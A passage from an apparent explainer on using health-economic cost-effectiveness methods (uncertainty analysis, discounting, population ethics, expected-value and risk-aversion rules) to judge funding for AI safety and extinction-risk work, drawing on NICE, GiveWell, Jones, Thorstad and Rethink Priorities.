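In the baseline, more than 98% of runs recommend spending either nothing or at least 1% of GDP, so the 8.1% is an average of very different recommendations. It is also about half the 15.8% that the model gives when each input is set to its central value. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* explains why this happens. When a model is non-linear, the average result differs from the result at the average inputs.

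In slides from August 2025, Jones drew a more modest conclusion from the same runs, that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify.

These results depend heavily on the ranges. An even spread from 0% to 2% gives only a 19% chance that the risk is below 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate for this century. A log-uniform distribution from 0.01% to 2% has an average of 0.38%. If we use that distribution for the risk and keep Jones's other ranges, the best amount to spend is zero in about two-thirds of runs, instead of one-third.

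### When the distributions are opinions

Critics can fairly object that these distributions describe opinions. NICE says that analysts should choose each distribution to represent the available evidence, not arbitrarily. For a cancer drug, the spread usually reflects how much the results varied between patients in a trial, but Jones's range for how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove does not come from any data.

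The table shows how much this matters for the invented alignment programme. Each row uses a distribution that a reasonable person might choose, and the threshold is $100 million per basis point in every row.

| Assumed effect, in basis points | Average effect | Chance the programme is worth its cost | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.01 to 10 | 1.45 | 33% | +$45 million |
| Log-uniform, 0.001 to 10 | 1.09 | 25% | +$9 million |
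| Log-uniform, 0.01 to 5 | 0.80 | 26% | −$20 million |
| Log-uniform, 0.01 to 100 | 10.9 | 50% | +$986 million |
| Uniform, 0.01 to 10 | 5.0 | 90% | +$400 million |

Lowering the bottom of the range to a tenth of its value leaves the programme barely worth funding on average, while halving the top makes it not worth funding. The result therefore depends mainly on how good the best case could be, which is the hardest part to know. Switching from a log-uniform to a uniform distribution with the same limits raises the chance of success from 33% to 90%.

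Defenders of the method reply that a funder has to decide anyway, and that a single best guess is also an opinion but hides its uncertainty. Medicine faces a milder form of the problem. *Comprehensive Review of Methods to Assess Uncertainty in Health Economic Evaluations* (2023) found that the methods rely heavily on quantifying uncertainty, which may require asking experts more often. NICE accepts formal expert elicitation when data are lacking.

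This is a good argument for stating a range, but the output is still no more reliable than the input. A 33% chance that a drug is cost-effective summarises evidence from patients. The 33% for the alignment programme follows from the funder's decision to treat three tenfold ranges as equally likely, and running the model more times would not add any evidence.

Analysts can sometimes avoid choosing a distribution by calculating a switching value, the value of an input at which the decision changes. NICE suggests this for highly uncertain inputs and asks analysts to state how far the switching value is from their best estimate. For the alignment programme, the switching value is one basis point. People who disagree about the exact effect may still agree on whether it is above that. If they don't, they at least know which disagreement they need to resolve.

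### When the model is wrong

Drawing inputs at random can't reveal a mistake in the equation that uses them. All 10 million of Jones's runs used the equation that counts only one year of costs. With every year's cost included and the same input ranges, the best amount to spend is zero in about 84% of runs instead of 33%. Even if the extinction risk can be as high as 10%, the best amount is still zero in about half of runs. Correcting the equation therefore changes the share of runs in which spending nothing is best more than either of Jones's variants does.

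Doubt about the form of a model, which health economists call structural uncertainty, can matter more than doubt about any input. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 0.6, the risk is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If avoiding a catastrophe instead requires six things to go right, each with a probability of 0.6, the risk is about 95%. When each probability is drawn from between 0.5 and 0.7, the first model never gives a risk above 12% and the second never gives one below 88%, so either model would look fairly precise to someone who hadn't seen the other.

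A distribution can also contain a structural assumption. The invented programme's effect ranges from 0.01 to 10 basis points, which excludes any chance of harm. If the programme had more than about a 15% chance of backfiring and raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, it would no longer be worth its cost on average.

The standard remedy is to try several models. NICE asks for a representative range of plausible scenarios, and analysts can also combine models by giving each a weight. In medicine, according to *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, models that are all plausible in the short term can give widely varying results over patients' lifetimes. But medical analysts can reject a model that doesn't fit the first few years of a trial, or that contradicts long-term records of similar patients. AI researchers have no record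 of catastrophes to compare their models with, so the weights are also a matter of opinion. Giving equal weight to the two six-step models produces a risk of 50%, a figure that neither model produces by itself.

Trying several models is still worthwhile, because some conclusions hold in all of them. Gan's break-even share for computing power, for example, was the same at high and low starting risks. A funder can be more confident in such a result than in the average of models that disagree.

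### Why the most promising estimate tends to be too high

Funders use cost-effectiveness estimates to choose between projects, but the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose a funder compares 20 projects that would each lower the risk by exactly one basis point, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The highest estimate will then typically be about seven times too high, and the funder will pick that project because its benefit was overestimated the most.

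Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model performs worse on new data than on the data used to choose it. The curse is most harmful when some estimates are much less certain than others. A funder who compares bed nets with alignment research may prefer the research partly because its estimates are less certain.

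GiveWell has faced this criticism too. Noah Haber, a winner of its contest for critiques of its work, argued that GiveWell would tend to fund programmes whose estimates happened to be too high, and suggested ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile of a Monte Carlo simulation. The invented alignment programme's 20th percentile is 0.04 basis points, or $2.5 billion per basis point, so the funder would reject it.

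GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, rejects using the 20th percentile because GiveWell already lowers estimates that rest on weak evidence, and doing both would penalise uncertain programmes twice. For instance, it cuts the estimated effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87% because no other study has replicated the result and deworming had much smaller effects on schooling. GiveWell also admits to using some noisy data without enough scepticism. Its figures implied that mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide made bed nets 59% less effective in Chad but only 14% less effective in neighbouring Nigeria.

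Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage. They start with a prior, which is what they would have expected before seeing the new estimate, and move the estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further.

Suppose a funder's prior is that $100 million of alignment work lowers the risk by about 0.1 basis points, and that this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A new analysis then estimates that one project would lower the risk by 10 basis points. If both kinds of uncertainty are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, shrinkage gives these results:

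| Likely error in the new estimate | Central estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 4.3 basis points |
| A factor of 10 | 1 basis point |
| A factor of 100 | 0.25 basis points |

Shrinkage is the right response to the optimizer's curse, but its result depends on the prior. In the middle row, a prior of 0.01 basis points would give an estimate of 0.32 instead of 1, and a prior of 1 would give 3.2. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the prior, arguably even more so when people have selected the best results. They propose a less sensitive method, but it is meant for companies that run online experiments on a large scale and can compare each result with many others. GiveWell can draw on repeated trials of some programmes, but it still says it doesn't know whether its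 adjustments bring it closer to the truth. An AI safety funder has no measured effects on catastrophic risk, so its prior is another guess.

How much this matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, finds that people who only want to avoid choosing a worse option can do well with uncorrected estimates, while those who need to know how good their chosen option is should correct them. The same applies to AI safety. If a funder has the same prior for several alignment projects, and the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the high estimates but leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the funder is choosing between the best alignment project and bed nets, the size of the correction can determine which one ranks higher.

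## Should future benefits be discounted, and do people not yet born count?

The estimate that one basis point of extinction risk is worth 32 million life-years gives a year of life in 2066 the same weight as one in 2027. Most health economists would discount the later year. At a rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit 40 years away counts a quarter as much as the same benefit today.

Analysts discount costs because money that a health system doesn't need until later can do something useful in the meantime. They discount health benefits partly for consistency. If they discounted only costs, a screening programme would look more cost-effective with each year the NHS delayed it, so the best plan would be never to start.

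The UK government's formula separates the reasons for discounting. Its current values come from HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the official manual for appraising public spending:

discount rate = impatience + (income growth × rate at which extra income loses value) + allowance for catastrophe

3.5% = 0.5% + (2% × 1) + 1%

- **Impatience** is a preference for having benefits sooner, whatever they are.
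- **Rising incomes** make later money less valuable. If people get 2% richer every year, an extra pound means about 2% less to them each year.
- **Catastrophe** might destroy a project's benefits or leave nobody to enjoy them.

Rising incomes are a good reason to discount money but not health, since a year of life is not worth less to a richer person. The Treasury therefore leaves income growth out of its discount rate for health, which gives a rate of 1.5%.

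| Body | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|
| NICE | 3.5% for both costs and health; 1.5% in exceptional cases |
| UK Treasury | 3.5% for the first 30 years, then lower; 1.5% for health |
| US federal agencies | 3% and 7%, with results at both |

The US discount rates of 3% and 7% come from guidance issued in 2003, which President Trump ordered agencies to return to in January 2025. The 3% rate approximates how people trade present consumption against future consumption, and the 7% rate approximates the return on private investment. Shulman and Thornley used both rates for their catastrophe programme.

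NICE said in its last review of methods that there was "an evidence-based case" for lowering its main discount rate from 3.5% to 1.5%, but it kept 3.5% because of the wider policy implications, according to *NICE methods process review post consultation key messages* (2022) from the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body. The choice matters most for prevention. If the HPV vaccine prevents a cancer 40 years from now, that benefit counts for 25% of its full weight at 3.5% and 55% at 1.5%. NICE's committees rarely allow the lower rate. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament lists one appraisal where they accepted it and another where they accepted it in part.

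The Treasury's rates may change too. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommended a standard rate of 3%, partly because the 2% growth figure covers the years from 1949 to 1999. It also recommended 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism, which protect society from severe shocks and are most valuable when things go badly. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe seems to fit this description.

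### When the model already contains the catastrophe

Applying the 1% allowance for catastrophe to AI safety work can count the same danger twice. Suppose AI will either kill everyone in ten years or never do so, and a programme lowers the probability that it does from 10% to 9.99%. Everyone then has an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of living through each later year. Those years need no further 1% annual discount for the risk that AI kills everyone, because the programme's benefits occur only if AI has not done so, and in this example the danger has passed by then.

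Removing the Treasury's whole 1% allowance would go too far, because the analyst should still account for other dangers, such as pandemics. The allowance covers disruptions such as natural disasters, and it includes a small premium because most projects bring the largest benefits when people are already well off. It can't be a simple estimate of extinction risk, since 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of extinction within a century. Jones avoids double-counting by modelling AI risk explicitly and using a discount factor of 0.99 a year to cover other existential risks.

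Freeman and Groom instead subtract half a percentage point from the discount rate to account for disasters, because a severe shock might make people poorer, and poorer people would value the benefits of today's investments more. The risk of a disaster is a reason to invest more for the future if some people would survive it, but less if nobody would, unless the investment could prevent the extinction.

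### Forty years of life at different rates

At a 3.5% discount rate, a person with 40 years left to live has 21.4 discounted life-years, the sum of yearly weights that fall from 1 ÷ 1.035 in the first year to 1 ÷ 1.035⁴⁰ in the last. If a catastrophe would kill this person in ten years, preventing it saves only the last 30 years, which are worth 13.0 discounted life-years. The other 8.3 come from the first ten years, which the person would live through anyway.

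The table repeats the calculation at other rates. The last column adds up every future year, per person, assuming the population stays the same size forever.

| Yearly rate | 40 years, starting now | The last 30 of those years | Weight of a life-year 200 years away | All future years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13.3 | 6.3 | 0.0001% | 14.3 |
| 3.5% | 21.4 | 13.0 | 0.1% | 28.6 |
| 1.5% | 29.9 | 20.7 | 5% | 66.7 |
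| 0.5% | 36.2 | 26.4 | 37% | 200 |
| 0% | 40 | 30 | 100% | No limit |

Discounting at 3.5% cuts the benefit to people alive today by about a factor of two. Double-counting the risk of catastrophe matters even less, since removing the whole allowance for it would lower the rate to 2.5% and raise the value of the last 30 years from 13.0 to 16.4 years.

Discounting also affects the alternatives. If the catastrophe would come in ten years, Option A, the invented institute that lowers extinction risk by one basis point for $100 million, costs about $4 per life-year without discounting and about $10 with discounting at 3.5%. A child saved by a bed net also gains most of the added years of life far in the future, so discounting raises the cost of bed nets from about $80 to $200 per life-year. The comparison between the two therefore barely changes. By contrast, NunoSempere's range for how much the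 AI safety field has lowered the risk spans a factor of 200.

How much later generations count depends almost entirely on the discount rate. At 3.5%, one death today counts as much as about 970 deaths in 200 years, and including everyone who will ever be born adds only a third to the value of the people now alive. At 0.5%, including them makes the total more than five times as large, and at 0% the total has no limit. This is why a 5% rate made Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity project look about 10,000 times less cost-effective.

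Many philosophers think impatience is a poor reason to count a life for less, because the date of a death doesn't change how bad it is for the person who dies. A government could reply that it represents today's voters, who are impatient. Freeman and Groom keep the 0.5% for impatience, but note that there is little good evidence on what society prefers. They recommend also reporting undiscounted benefits for projects that affect several generations, so that people can debate fairness separately. For anything beyond about 125 years, they would replace the standard rates with an explicit analysis of welfare.

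### Is it a loss if someone is never born?

Even with no discounting, someone might leave future generations out of the calculation. If a government buries nuclear waste that poisons people in 2200, most would agree that their suffering matters. But if everyone dies in 2036, nobody will exist in 2200 to be harmed. Counting the loss of future generations requires the further claim that it is good for more happy people to exist.

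On the "total" view in population ethics, creating a person who has 50 happy years is as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone who already exists. On "person-affecting" views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction is bad mainly because it kills the people alive at the time. Lewis based his estimate on existing people because so many reject the total view. Philosophers have not settled the question, and cost-effectiveness analysis can't settle it, but an analyst can report the result under both views.

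Counting one more generation nearly doubles the best level of spending on AI safety in Jones's model, from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. In this variant, society also cares about a future generation as large as today's population. Jones values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a typical American, who is about 40, because a newborn has more life ahead. Including them roughly triples the value of what a catastrophe would destroy.

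Those percentages come from the version of Jones's model that counts only one year of costs. If the model counts all ten years, the same variant raises the best amount to spend each year from nothing to about 5% of GDP, or more than $1 trillion.

### The argument from numbers

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for hundreds of millions of years.

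If people not yet born count, they outnumber everyone alive by so much that they dominate the calculation. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. With lifespans of 100 years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill considered a much smaller future, with 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, or 10¹⁴ in total. Option A would then save a life for one cent. If it lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a basis point, it would save a life for $10, still 500 times cheaper than bed nets. On this argument, alignment work could therefore be worth funding even if its effect were far smaller than estimated.

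The argument depends on the assumptions that humanity would recover from smaller catastrophes and that it would have a long future if it survived this danger. Economists and philosophers have challenged both assumptions without rejecting the total view or discounting future lives.

### Would humanity recover from a smaller catastrophe?

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) question Parfit's assumption that survivors would rebuild. If half of humanity died and the population never caught up to what it would have been, half of all future lives would be lost too.

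They compare risks using a "long-term value ratio", the percentage of long-run lives lost divided by the percentage of current lives lost. Extinction destroys 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. If a catastrophe kills half the current population but reduces later generations by only 5%, its ratio is 0.1. The ratio indicates cost-effectiveness only if governments have already allocated their money so that the next dollar saves the same expected number of current lives whichever risk it goes to. In that case, a donor who cares about the long run should fund work to reduce the risk with the highest ratio.

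Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. Economists have several models of this, which give different answers:

| What determines family size | After a catastrophe that kills many people but destroys no property | Long-term value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Limited natural resources (Malthusian model) | Each survivor has more land and income, so families grow until the population recovers | Below 1 |
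| Social norms | Families stay the same size, so the population stays proportionally smaller | 1 |
| Parents' income and time (Barro-Becker model) | Survivors can afford more children, but higher wages make time spent on children more costly | Above or below 1 |

In Alexandrie and Eden's version of the Barro-Becker model, the population partly recovers if the catastrophe kills fewer than 13% of people. If it kills more, the higher cost of parents' time dominates, and the long-run population loss is proportionally larger than the initial loss. The ratio of long-run to initial loss peaks at just under 2.4, when about 35% of people die. Alexandrie and Eden warn against concluding anything from this except that ratios above 1 are possible.

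The more robust result concerns catastrophes that destroy people and property together. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all factories, homes and machines. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages don't change, and couples have as many children as they would have had. The population therefore stays half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.

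Alexandrie and Eden give the example of combining bed nets with investment. Saving a life costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If this makes the population permanently larger by one part in 8 billion, and the future contains 10²⁴ lives, as in Greaves and MacAskill's overall estimate, every $100 spent adds about 275 billion future lives. That is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden don't ask anyone to take the number literally, since it assumes that today's economics of parenthood will hold indefinitely. But if an enormous future can justify almost any spending on extinction risk, the same reasoning can justify spending on bed nets.

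The framework's main weakness is its assumption that governments have balanced their spending across risks, which nothing suggests they have done. If they neglect AI risk, the next dollar spent on it could prevent more deaths than a dollar spent elsewhere, and AI safety would be the better choice even at an equal ratio. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that real projects rarely target one size of catastrophe. Pandemic preparedness, for example, makes mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics all less likely. This makes the comparison less clear but doesn't favour either side.

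The result is a reason not to dismiss AI catastrophes that leave survivors. If someone used AI to make a weapon that killed a third of humanity, the loss to future generations could be close to a third of the loss from extinction, or more.

### Surviving one danger to face the next

Anyone who survives an AI catastrophe could still die in a later one. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much this matters, starting from a model in which every century has the same value and the same extinction risk.

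Let *v* be the value of a century and *r* the risk of extinction in each one. Humanity would then survive for (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries on average, which is four if the risk is 20%. Surviving this century secures its value and the chance of later ones, which together are worth *v*/*r*. Work that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk lowers the risk by *f* × *r*, so its benefit is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which equals *f* × *v*.

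The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, because a higher risk gives safety work more to prevent but also shortens the future that the work protects. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century.

A reduction in risk of one basis point brings less benefit the more dangerous the future is. This table shows the model's results for option A, assuming 8 billion people in every century.

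| Risk in every century | Expected future | Life-years saved by one basis point | Option A's cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 400 million | 25 cents |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 8 billion | About 1 cent |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 80 billion | About 0.1 cents |

If the risk stays at 20% per century, counting future generations raises the benefit of lowering the risk by one basis point about twelvefold, from 32 million life-years to 400 million. That increase is much smaller than the uncertainty about what alignment work achieves. If option A lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a basis point, it would cost $250 per life-year, compared with $80 for bed nets. If the risk were instead 0.1% per century, the same reduction would cost $1.25 per life-year, far less than bed nets.

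Even if the population grows or lives keep improving, reducing risk is worth less when the risk is high. Thorstad models the value of a century as growing with the square of time, so the tenth century from now is worth 100 times the first. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 50,000 times if it is 0.2%. People who think the risk is high can't simply add an enormous future to the calculation, because by their own estimates humanity probably won't survive to see it.

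In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies the same reasoning to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity project. For their lowest cost estimates, 13 cents to $5 per life-year, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years and that the project would lower biological risk for that whole period. If the total risk is 20% per century and the project lowers it only in the first century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 per life-year.

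The future may also have fewer people. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, at most about 30 billion more people will ever be born. Reducing the risk by one basis point would then save about 3 million future lives as well as 800,000 current ones. However, fertility trends from a world without superintelligence are weak evidence about a world that has built it and survived.

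### Is this an unusually dangerous time?

The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. If humanity is in such a period and gets through it, the future could be very long and safe.

Thorstad accepts that this would restore the argument from numbers, but only if the perils end soon and the risk afterwards is very low. This table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk during the perils is 20% per century.

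| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

If the perils last 50 centuries, humanity has only about a 1-in-70,000 chance of surviving them, so even a drop in risk to 0.01% per century afterward adds almost nothing to the value of reducing risk now. Similarly, someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend should do almost anything to survive it, but surviving the weekend would hardly help if the danger lasted a year.

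Thorstad considers three reasons the risk might fall so far and finds them all too weak. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how that would make it hundreds of times safer. It might settle other planets, which would protect it from asteroids but not from a superintelligence that could follow it there. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, while the main worry is new technology, and the model's main result assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety.

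Thorstad leaves aside the most important argument here, that AI itself might end the perils. An advanced AI that reliably did what people intended could help detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. If so, solving alignment would remove one danger and reduce most of the others. This makes a short time of perils more plausible for AI than for asteroids or pandemics. But besides avoiding a catastrophe, humanity would have to keep the AI under control for centuries, and whoever controlled it would have to use it well. If humanity survives only because it decides not to build superintelligence, it still faces the other risks and the temptation to build superintelligence later.

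### How long does a reduction in risk last?

Thorstad's models measure time in whole centuries, which makes them awkward to apply to a danger that may come within a decade. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for Rethink Priorities, presents a version that uses years. It lets the risk and the value of a year change over time in many different ways, and adds "persistence", which is how long an action keeps the risk lower. For example, a law that restricted computing power for AI might last only five years before a new government repealed it.

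In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, the risk of extinction is 0.22% a year, or about 20% over a century, and then falls to 0.01% a year. An action halves the risk for five years, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. The table gives the action's value in years of life at today's level. It also gives results for an action that lasts ten times as long and for a risk that never falls.

| The action halves the risk for | Risk stays at 0.22% a year | Risk falls to 0.01% a year after a century |
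|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 29 years |
| 50 years | 24 years | 290 years |

Persistence and the later risk each change the answer by about a factor of ten or more. The usual shortcut, which multiplies a reduction in risk by the number of future lives, leaves out both. Muñoz Morán finds that such shortcuts are right only in a few special cases, usually when both the risk and the value of each period are constant.

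An action can also stop making a difference if something else would have produced the same result later. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a forum post, points out that the measurable effects of global health projects fade within years or decades, and argues that the effects of lowering extinction risk would also fade quickly. According to the post, Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model counts no effects after 3023. The comparison with global health is weak, because later events can undo a gain in health or income but can't undo extinction. The argument is stronger for work that only delays a catastrophe. If alignment research prevents a disaster in 2032 but a similar one kills everyone in 2040, the research has given each person eight more years of life, and no distant generation benefits.

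## Should decisions follow the expected-value ranking?

Health bodies mostly fund treatments by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by probability. A funder who applies the same rule to catastrophes ranks a small chance of saving everyone against a near-certainty of saving a few thousand people.

The usual defence of following the expected-value ranking is that good and bad surprises average out over many decisions. The NHS pays for hundreds of treatments, so those that do better than expected roughly offset those that do worse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government can also ignore a project's risk if it spreads the gains and losses thinly over many taxpayers. Neither argument works for extinction, because it can happen only once and each person would lose everything.

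Another defence of ranking by expected value applies even to decisions made only once. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising average value on some scale. But people can choose the scale, so the proof doesn't require them to treat 8 billion deaths as exactly 8 billion times as bad as one.

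### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

If only people now alive count, a $100 million grant with a 1-in-400,000 chance of preventing extinction saves 20,000 lives on average, at $5,000 each, which matches bed nets. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, a chance of 1 in 50 quintillion is enough to match them. Nobody can tell a project with that chance from one with no chance at all, so almost any proposal could outrank bed nets. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

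One response is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 (one basis point) as zero, because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men didn't worry about it. But a funder who followed Buffon would fund a programme that lowers the risk by two basis points and reject the four grants that make it up if each were judged separately, because each lowers the risk by only half a basis point.

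The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a more general difficulty. Suppose someone is certain to save a million lives and can swap this for a 99.9% chance of saving ten times as many. They can keep making swaps of this kind, and each one looks worthwhile. After 23,000 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is one in 10 billion. To avoid this, they must refuse a swap at some point, giving up a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability.

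No rule escapes this problem completely, but the case for alignment work doesn't have to rely on such extreme odds. Option A, the hypothetical $100 million institute, lowers extinction risk by 1 in 10,000. That is close to an American's yearly chance of dying in a road crash, a risk governments spend heavily to reduce. Fanaticism is a strong objection to calculations that rely on 10²⁴ future lives, but it has little force when a calculation counts only people alive today.

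### When the average has no limit

For some losses, the expected value doesn't exist. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind in 2009, in work on climate change, and called it the dismal theorem.

Suppose an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable whenever consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. Suppose also that each further tenfold fall is only ten times less likely than the one before:

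| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's level | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |

The entries in the last column keep growing, so their sum has no limit. By expected value, society should then give up almost everything it has today to pass on a little more to that future. The probabilities fall this slowly because a few observations of ordinary conditions provide little information about extreme ones. Economists call such distributions heavy-tailed. Estimates of AI risk are based on even less evidence than Weitzman's climate example.

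The standard reply is that losses have a maximum. If a death is worth $10 million, the deaths of all 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, which is enormous but finite. Jones's models of AI spending avoid the theorem by giving life a finite value. William Nordhaus, another economist, pointed out that the theorem also depends on special assumptions about people's aversion to risk and the shape of the tail.

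Limiting the possible loss makes it possible to calculate an average again, but the result then depends on the limit chosen. A limit of 8 billion lives gives sensible results, but one of 10²⁴ lives brings back fanaticism. Using death as the limit also assumes that a catastrophe can't leave people worse off than dead.

Even when an average exists, a few rare cases can account for much of it, as in the 2023 cross-cause model from Rethink Priorities.

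### Gambles that probably achieve nothing

If option A works as planned, there is still a 99.99% chance that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives. Many donors would rather save 20,000 people with bed nets. This is an aversion to risk, but risk aversion can mean several things:

- **Avoiding the worst** means giving extra weight to the worst states of the world.
- **Difference-making** means disliking the chance that one's own money achieves nothing or does harm.
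- **Ambiguity aversion** means disliking options whose probabilities are unknown.

The first two can give opposite answers. The philosopher Lara Buchak models risk aversion by shrinking the probabilities of better outcomes, for instance by squaring them. Applied to the difference a grant makes, squaring turns option A's 1-in-10,000 chance into 1 in 100 million:

| Power applied to the probability | Option A's cost per life saved, after weighting |
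|---|---|
| 1 (no risk aversion) | $125 |
| 1.1 | $310 |
| 1.4 | $5,000, the same as bed nets |
| 2 | $1.25 million |

Squaring has the opposite effect when the funder applies it to the state of the world. If the chance of survival rises from 90% to 90.01%, its square rises by 1.8 basis points instead of one, so option A becomes almost twice as valuable.

A public agency should care about the state of the world, because it doesn't matter to survivors whose grant saved them. If returns didn't fall, 500 grants like option A would together cut a 10% risk to 5%, yet funders who each looked only at the difference their own grant made would refuse to pay for any of them. A private donor can reasonably want to achieve something with their own money, but that preference doesn't change the value of the work.

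In a 2023 study, Rethink Priorities tested how much risk aversion matters. It invented 12 projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million, and compared them with the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys bed nets, and with animal charities. For the existential risk projects, it counted only the benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years. This table shows four of the projects, with results for a risk-neutral donor.

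| Project | Chance it changes the risk | Chance it helps, if it has an effect | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy life-years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| Scenario 9 | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 |
| AMF | | | | 19 |

Because the estimates were so imprecise, the study treated two causes as competitive unless one was at least ten times as cost-effective as the other. To be ten times as cost-effective as AMF, a project had to lower the risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, which means it could cost at most about $670 million per basis point. NunoSempere's median estimate for AI safety work, $26.7 million per basis point, is well below that limit, while Lewis's $100 billion is about 150 times the limit.

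NunoSempere's numbers are probably too optimistic by the study's standard, though. The average effect is 136 basis points per $1 billion, and the study classed projects with expected reductions above about 50 as implausible.

Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost equal expected reductions in risk, but scenario 7 has an 81% chance of lowering the risk and scenario 9 only 11%. Both have a 9% chance of raising it, though the increase would typically be much larger in scenario 9. A risk-averse donor would clearly prefer to fund scenario 7, while a risk-neutral donor would have almost no preference.

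At low levels of every kind of risk aversion in the study, projects that were very likely to lower the risk stayed competitive with AMF and with campaigns to free hens from cages. At moderate levels, only some did, depending on the kind of risk aversion. The hen campaigns did well at nearly all reasonable levels, but their value depends on how much a hen's suffering counts. They produced the equivalent of 1,132 healthy life-years per $1,000 with Rethink Priorities' own animal weights and 73 with much lower ones.

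### Precaution and the worst case

Several decision rules avoid ranking options by their average. Each needs different information, and most still use cost-effectiveness somewhere.

| Rule | What the decision-maker must know | Where cost-effectiveness enters |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The worst result of each option | Only in choosing between options with equally bad worst results |
| Precaution | Which serious harms are plausible and irreversible | In choosing between precautions |
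| Fixed risk limit | The risk with and without each measure | In finding the cheapest way to meet the limit |
| Minimax regret | The result of every option in every scenario | In the results themselves, which include costs |

Maximin means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it is usually a poor guide, since nearly everything people do could end in disaster. But he defends it when the worst case is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities, and avoiding the danger doesn't require giving up too much.

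AI meets the first condition and arguably the second. Whether it meets the third depends on the policy, since a safety test is cheap but a long pause could be very expensive. Maximin may not favour a ban on advanced AI, because the worst result is extinction with or without a ban. If advanced AI is never built, a pandemic it could have stopped might kill everyone. Maximin also requires the same sacrifice whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion.

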